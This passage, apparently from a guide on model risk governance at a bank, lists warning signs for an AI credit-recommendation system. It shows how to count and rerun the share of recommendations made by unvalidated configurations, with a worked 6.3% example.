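| Share of recommendations that reviewers overrule | A sharp fall with no matching gain in tested accuracy |
| Test cases graded, compared with the plan | Below 90% |
| Exceptions in force | Any renewed twice |
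| Conditions of approval past their due date | Any |

Some of these warning signs have innocent explanations. Reviewers may overrule a new model less often because it is better, or spend less time on each file because its summaries are clearer. The table therefore compares how often reviewers overrule the model with its tested accuracy, and a warning should lead to a conversation with the credit team before anyone changes the system.

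The count of unvalidated decisions is the most useful, and it takes little work to produce. The bank gives every approved configuration an identifier and has the software store the identifier of the configuration that made each recommendation. A monthly query then compares the stored identifiers with the approved ones. Suppose the approved configuration handled 9,370 of the 10,000 applications, an unvalidated fallback handled 300, and the approved model handled 330 on a day when an engineer was trying a lower effort setting. The bank can tell its chief risk officer that 6.3% of the month's recommendations came from unvalidated configurations. It can also rerun those 630 applications with the approved configuration and review them as it would after a rollback.
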